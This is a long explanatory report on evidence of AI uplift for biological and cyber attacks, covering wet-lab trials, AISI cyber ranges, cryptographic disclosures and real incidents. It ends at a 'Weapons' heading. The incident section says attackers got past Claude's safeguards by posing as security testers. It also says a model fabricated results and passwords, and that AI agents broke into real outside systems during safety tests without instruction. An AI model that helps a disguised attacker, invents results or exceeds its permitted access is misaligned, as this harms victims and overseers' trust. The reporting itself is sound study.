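On a long virology design task in the study, participants with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task. They suspect that AI helped on other tasks partly by finding the right literature, and that handing out the paper removed this advantage. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help. But if they are right, measured uplift depends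 on how good the control group's sources are as well as on how good the model is.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance in a physical laboratory rather than on a computer. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone for four hours a day in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for meeting them.

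The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of those without it (6.6 percent).

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they took about six fewer days on average. They also got further through the other tasks, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That makes sense for skills like keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to show than to describe.

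An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), took a similar approach at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. With about ten participants, it found no significant difference between the AI group and the control group, though the AI group did somewhat better. A sample that small can show that a trial is practical, but it provides very little evidence about the size of the effect.

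### What a null result can rule out

Active Site's result has become the sceptics' best evidence, so it is important to be clear about which effects it excludes. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to under 2 percent or raising it to about 17 percent, but hard to reconcile with a much larger increase. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly summarises this as "some confidence there was not a large effect".

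A doubling of the odds of success is well inside the trial's uncertainty interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of finding a significant result.

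Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. Both figures were much too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, lies within the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, but it is less certain that they misjudged how much AI helps. Dario Amodei estimated that models were doubling or tripling the likelihood of success by mid-2025. A doubling is inside the interval, and a tripling is just outside it. A fivefold effect, which respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* linked to a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak, is far above the interval.

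After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate for novices using mid-2025 models, but it is an average, and the participants were mostly ordinary students who may have used the models badly. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. A determined attacker who was good at using AI might benefit more.

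### Why the novices failed

Many readers took Active Site's result as proof that laboratory skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and method before doing any work by hand. A computer should be able to help with that choice.

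The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because they had requested the right pieces, but many had also requested several wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore about 41 percent, not the 21 percent that the original count implied. The models had often given bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

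The 41 percent figure may overstate how well the average novice would do, since people who chose correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. The reanalysis is still important because developers can fix bad advice, and seem to be doing so, but they have less control over a novice's manual skill. If bad advice caused much of the failure, the 2025 results will not stay reassuring for long.

### Trained biologists and the models of 2026

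An attacker with some training has less to learn and can spot more of a model's errors. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise spent 16 hours writing a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but their protocols still contained 4.3 fatal errors on average. The best of them had two, and Anthropic had set fewer than 1.8 as the level that would concern it.

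In the same trial series, protocols written with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, while those written with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. But the newer model is unlikely to be worse at virology. The groups had only about ten people each, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. A gap of one error may therefore not reflect a difference between the models, and the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was only slightly larger.

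Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said it helped most in areas they knew least about. One of them suggested this was because people notice fewer mistakes outside their own field.

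Anthropic judges these results against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic now applies safeguards on the assumption that its strongest models can do this. A model reaches the higher one if it can significantly help create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September.

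*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. Teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are the graders' guesses, not a measured comparison with people who worked without the model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would cross it.

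The evidence relies heavily on human judgement, which is a serious weakness. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion depends on models failing to show good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas when people test them. Such tests are slow and use small groups, and a different panel of graders might set a different threshold.

### Why the trials disagree

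| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two unnamed LLMs | Small teams | Written attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Slightly better, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 in each group | Written acquisition plan | Score about 2.5 times as high |
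| Zhang and colleagues | Several, mid-2025 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | About 17 percent correct, against 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Several, mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2 percent succeeded, against 6.6 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 biologists with doctorates | Written protocol | Significantly better, still with fatal errors |

The trials by Zhang and Hong and their colleagues used many of the same models but reached opposite headline results, so the models' dates cannot explain the difference. The tasks probably explain it. A wrong detail that would lose one question on an exam can ruin two weeks of laboratory work, and the novice may never learn which detail it was. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the leaders of the Active Site trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that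 looked plausible but were wrong".

A study's date matters especially when comparing results from 2024 with those from 2026. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a null result for it is almost no evidence about current models. The largest laboratory trial is also becoming dated, because developers released four stronger models in the six months Active Site took to publish the results. Active Site planned a follow-up for late 2026.

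Finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle to faster trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. That is less than the estimated cost of LAB-Bench, a leading biology exam, but the trial took four people more than a year. METR suggests running a trial about every six months and relying on exams in between. That would work for a model that stays on a company's servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a trial brings bad news, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

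The trials also concentrate on one kind of attacker. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, criticise developers' tests for focusing too narrowly on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglecting states, organised groups and chemical weapons. Both laboratory trials support this criticism because they tested novices working alone. No published trial appears to measure how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

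### Microsoft's screening test and the limits of the weapons ban

AI can also help an attacker disguise a dangerous DNA order. In work published in October 2025, a Microsoft team used AI design tools to produce about 76,000 versions of toxins and other dangerous proteins, with altered sequences that might still have worked. When the team ran these versions through the software that DNA companies use to screen orders, some of the programs missed many of them. After the software makers issued a patch, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

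The episode is encouraging because the researchers told the software makers first and the patch mostly worked. But the remaining 3 percent is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of those sequences would be harmful. The team never made any of them. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the team was warned that doing so could be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

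Chatbots seem to be less capable than specialised design tools at producing biological designs that evade screening. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the model's designs could either get past screening or assemble into the intended product, but not reliably both. It did worse than two of the company's earlier models. CSIS expects design tools to improve until screening based on lists of known threats fails, but says that designing entirely new harmful organisms was well beyond the most advanced systems at the time of writing.

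The warning to Microsoft reflects a limit on the whole field. A safety test arguably falls under the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for peaceful purposes. But proving that an AI-designed toxin works means making a new toxin, and an outsider may not be able to tell that work from a weapons programme. In the United States, anyone who misjudges what counts as peaceful also risks prosecution under section 175.

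Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a harmless virus, a written protocol or a computer's prediction. Each leaves questions that researchers cannot legally answer with another trial. The trials could overstate the danger if a real pathogen is harder to grow than Active Site's virus, or if a model knows less about it. They could also understate the danger, because they leave out stages that AI might make easier, such as obtaining materials. Governments could go somewhat further than companies in secure laboratories, but the treaty binds them too. A complete demonstration that the danger is real would require an experiment that comes close to making the weapon.

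### The sceptics' case and the replies

Peppin and colleagues made the best-known case for doubt in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They reviewed the research on chatbots and biological design tools and found it young, often speculative and weak in its methods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and called for better experiments. The experiments have improved a good deal since then. The conclusion still looks right for 2024's models, but it can't be extended to newer models that score more than twice as high as virologists on a virology exam.

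A more lasting objection concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. History partly supports her. CSIS recounts that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on anthrax and botulinum in the 1990s and failed, despite having up to two dozen technically trained members. Hyperdimensional adds that an attacker needs equipment and materials, which no chatbot can supply. The Active Site trial provided both, so it did not test this barrier.

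In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn to handle liquids accurately in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of teenagers learn for student competitions every year.

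Active Site's results support both sides. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on touch and judgement, yet more than half of the internet group grew them without AI. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, and the students in those competitions usually have teachers. The objection is strongest for beginners working alone and much weaker for a biology graduate, who already has the basic skills and may lack only advice on an unfamiliar problem.

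People who consider the risk serious argue that materials are easier to get, pointing to cheaper equipment and mail-order DNA. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, using DNA ordered from a company. They were experts, so the case shows that costs have fallen but not that success is easy. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) summarises a RAND report which found that general-purpose models can now do some of the design work too. Both examples still require a laboratory. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on the gap between what the tests measure and the real-world risk. That gap can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

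### Deterrence and interception

These results bear most directly on deterrence. In the opening illustration, AI raised the expected number of capable attackers who do not fear punishment from 0.1 to 10, a hundredfold increase. The trials of mid-2025 models found nothing close to that. Active Site's estimate for a typical task would raise the number from 0.1 to about 0.14, and the top of its range would raise it to 0.26. Small gains at each step might multiply over a long project, but they did not in this trial, where the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was about 1.3-fold, no higher than for a single task.

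In the summer of 2025, complete beginners' lack of skill was probably still protecting the public. That protection was incomplete even without AI, since five people finished using only the internet. It is unknown whether the protection still holds with the models of 2026, but the reanalysis of the chat logs gives some reason to think it has weakened.

Trained attackers raise a different problem for the law. They are far fewer than untrained ones, and they could do much of the work before chatbots existed. But a model that saves a biologist weeks of reading, or provides help that once required a colleague, also leaves police less time to discover a plot and fewer accomplices who might expose it. The 2026 results suggest more of this kind of help, although every plan the graders examined still had serious flaws.

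## What tests show about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks

Researchers can test AI's cyber abilities more directly than its biological ones. An attack on a replica of a company network uses real software and hurts nobody, so testers do not need a harmless substitute for the dangerous act. These tests are limited because a replica lacks much of what protects a working company.

### How a cyber range works

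The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps on many machines.

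A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an AI agent can carry out a whole attack. Testers give the agent a goal and leave it to work without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a range called The Last Ones to imitate a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

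An AI agent's reliability at each step matters more in longer attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying together the chances of success at each stage. If each of 32 steps worked 95 percent of the time, the attack would succeed 19 percent of the time; at 98 percent per step, it would succeed 52 percent of the time. This is a simplification, because real agents can retry a failed step, but it helps explain how a modest improvement in reliability can turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that often does.

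### Results by model

No model completed The Last Ones before 2026. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first to do so, finishing three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model in that comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners, finished six of ten. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial systems and that no other model had completed.

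The Last Ones became too easy to be an informative test of later models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps, according to The Decoder. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The new range follows many recommended security practices, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

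| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April release | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April release | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
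| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, was slower and more expensive, with a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. OpenAI rates both models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy, and AISI said its findings back up that rating. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

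A model with a perfect score on one range can still fail many other challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model failed to solve most medium and hard challenges and solved none at the "elite" level. But while attempting them, it found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Those flaws are more worrying than a test score because they exist in real products.

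AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI was unsure at the time whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump. The results for Zero Energy make a single jump less likely.

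### Why the computing budget matters

A model works through an attack by reading and writing text, which developers measure in tokens, or short pieces of words. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a higher one. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model could not finish within the token limit.

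A run of 100 million tokens cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If each run independently had a one-in-ten chance of taking over a network, 20 runs would cost an attacker about $1,700 and have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true on a test range. On a real network, a defender might notice the first failure and close the way in.

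Open-weight models cost even less. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, which performs about as well on this range as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap holds, a company that restricts a dangerous model gives defenders only some months to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities from an open model.

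### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones test network has no security staff, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Zero Energy test network has stronger controls, but nobody was watching it either, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

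The consulting firm Booz Allen came somewhat closer to real conditions by testing models on a network with intrusion-detection sensors. It scored them using the network's logs rather than the models' own accounts. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that Claude Mythos gained administrator control on every attempt when given one employee's stolen password or similar credential. Testing against sensors is still not the same as testing against an experienced person who notices something odd and disconnects a machine.

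Tests can also understate what AI could do in a real attack, because many real organisations are less secure than Zero Energy. When AI models accidentally reached outside systems during safety tests in the summer of 2026, most got in through simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians could be an easier target than AISI's hardest range.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests where people try to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can try again. Stopping a persistent attacker then depends largely on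 whether OpenAI notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

Tests on a cyber range can't predict what attackers will choose to do. Taking over one company's network is a serious crime but rarely a catastrophe. To cause billions of dollars in damage, an attacker would have to want to do so and hit either many companies or a few that many others depend on. Anterola and colleagues call The Last Ones the best public stand-in for this kind of ability, but they do not treat its scores as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

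### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker needs to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a working way to use that weakness. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence on Mythos Preview by the research group Epoch AI, examines these two skills separately.

The evidence on exploit-writing is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

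The evidence on finding flaws comes mainly from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to secure their own software. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, and it offered the organisations up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

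Those figures don't prove a leap in ability, because spending on the search rose at the same time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run the search with them. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also found little in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined. It reported one minor flaw and four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

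Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in exploiting flaws, while its advantage in finding them was probably smaller and lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. This is concerning because defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws, which older models could already do well, while attackers also benefit from being able to turn known, unrepaired flaws into break-ins.

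### Repairing software faster than attackers can use it

Defenders argue that the same models let them repair software before anyone attacks it. Several companies in Project Glasswing reported large gains. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. These companies had been given an expensive tool and chose what to report, but public records partly support their claims. The project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

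For a while, defenders seemed to be keeping up. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. That fits a16z's view that AI adds no net risk in cybersecurity. But by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

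A software fix protects only those who install it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to keep a scanner running on software its maker no longer supports, and a water company cannot easily restart the computers that control its pumps. Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the risk to these organisations, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

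Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the machine it is attacking, but a defender who lets an agent change a hospital's systems could cause the failure they are trying to prevent. a16z's claim is therefore most convincing for large software companies and least convincing for the organisations whose failure would kill people.

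### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the attacks are not yet practical on a large scale. The NSA has to protect secrets for decades, and it says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

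Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, so no single supplier can fix the problem by repairing its software. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

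Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, but one clue is that both companies will move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature design, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

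Neither company said a law had required it to tell the government, and it is hard to find one that did. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain kinds of incidents, but a mathematical discovery is not one of them. The law also requires large developers to summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they identify from using models internally, but that duty was not written for flaws in other people's cryptography. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not fit either, since it requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own products that attackers are already exploiting.

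No law clearly required the companies to keep the details secret, either. Export controls might apply if a company sent the details privately to someone abroad, but they generally exempt published research, and the First Amendment would make a ban on publishing mathematics hard to defend. The public was protected because two companies chose to be careful. They pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". A less careful discoverer could have published the attack or sold it.

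A duty to report such findings to the government would close part of this gap and impose little burden. The main objection is that intelligence agencies also break codes, so an agency that secretly learned of a weakness might prefer to exploit it rather than disclose it. Lawmakers would need to specify who decides when to tell the public.

The move to new encryption will be slow in any case. An executive order from June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving the most important systems to the new standards and gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Some equipment will need replacing because its software cannot be changed. New encryption also will not protect messages that someone has already copied.

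### Cheap intrusion and the law's four jobs

The ability of police to stop attacks before they start suffers most. A biological attack takes weeks or months to prepare, but a hacker with a capable AI agent may need only a computer, a few hundred dollars and a day. Since section 1030 does not cover owning malicious code, police may have no ground for an arrest until the attack is under way. A gang may also need fewer specialists, so if a company runs the model, it may be the only outsider able to notice the preparations.

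AI's effect on deterrence is less clear. The NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Most criminals want money and want to avoid prison. Some new attackers will live in countries where police can arrest them, and amateurs make mistakes. But by making attacks easier, AI allows gangs and intelligence officers beyond the reach of American courts to do more, and lack of skill will no longer hold back the few people who want destruction for its own sake.

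Compensation would fall further short, because more businesses would suffer the purely financial losses that negligence law rarely covers.

Governments can get better information about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks than about its biological capabilities. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, and could watch the model carry out the whole attack. But AISI published the result about two weeks after the release, and it relies on developers' cooperation for early access.

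## What reported incidents show

Incident reports record what people and AI systems have done on real networks, rather than in tests on a cyber range. In most of the serious cases since 2025, people used AI to commit familiar crimes, such as spying, theft or extortion, and police could arrest those they could identify and reach. In a few others, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during safety tests, although nobody had told them to. Criminal law hardly covers those break-ins because no human intended them, so the main legal questions have been who had to report them and who could investigate.

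### Government-backed spying

In 2025, a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded, according to Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*. Claude also invented some results, and passwords it claimed to have found did not work.

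Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service, then banned the accounts and told the authorities. No charges have become public, which is normal when the suspects work for a foreign government.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the operator to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Whenever security software recognised the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. In 2021, the United States had blamed the same group for the SolarWinds breach of government agencies and imposed sanctions on Russia. Those sanctions may have made spying harder, but they did not end it.

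### Theft and extortion

Police have done better against criminals within their reach. In October 2026 Seoul police announced a case against seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had no formal training in computing, though he had once run practice attacks for a security company. At the end of August he began using an AI coding agent and Artex, a tool that automates break-ins. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he got into 60 companies in the next 44 days. *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the group demanded a total of 360 million won, roughly $250,000, from 38 victims. The alleged ringleader now faces charges of extortion and of violating South Korea's network law,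 so police did not need a law about AI.

They have had less success with a series of bank break-ins that came to light a few weeks earlier. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal who combined Artex with models from three developers, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Splitting the work this way may prevent any developer from seeing the whole attack.

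In the United States, the largest extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic found that some of them had used Claude to break into a software provider and take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. The hackers claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers used by an energy company's customers. The FBI is investigating the collective. In October federal agents arrested a cybersecurity executive on extortion charges that may be linked to it (DiMolfetta, 2026: *Cybersecurity executive who helped hacking victims arrested on federal extortion charges*).

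| Attack | What the AI did | Who traced it | Legal result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Most of the operation | Anthropic | No public charges |
| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | Rewrote malware, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Anthropic | No public charges |
| Mexican government agencies | Found flaws, wrote attack code | Gambit Security | Attacker unknown |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Most of the work in some intrusions | Anthropic | FBI investigation; one arrest that may be linked |
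| South Korean theft ring | Automated break-ins | Seoul police | Alleged ringleader in custody |
| South Korean banks | Automated break-ins | CrowdStrike and Korean authorities | Police investigation |
| More than 100 company websites | Ran the break-ins | Outside researchers | No public charges |
| Thousands of stolen logins | Built and ran the attack | Google | No public charges |

The attacker in the Mexican case stole tax and voter data over about a month, starting in December 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reported that Claude at first identified the requests as malicious, but the attacker got round its safeguards. The attack on more than 100 companies' websites cost about $5,000, or less than $50 a company, according to an estimate in Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A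 Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). The theft that Google traced took under six hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026).

Some prosecutions involve AI only loosely. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reported that US prosecutors have indicted three people for allegedly stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and fool accounting departments. Red Hot Cyber describes charges against two brothers, both former government contractors, over the destruction of federal databases. One of them had asked an AI tool how to clear the logs afterwards, which he could have looked up elsewhere.

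In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended three-year sentence to a man with no technical background who had used chatbots to write ransomware. Police knew of no victims, but they could intervene this early because Japan, unlike the United States, makes it a crime to create malware.

### Weapons

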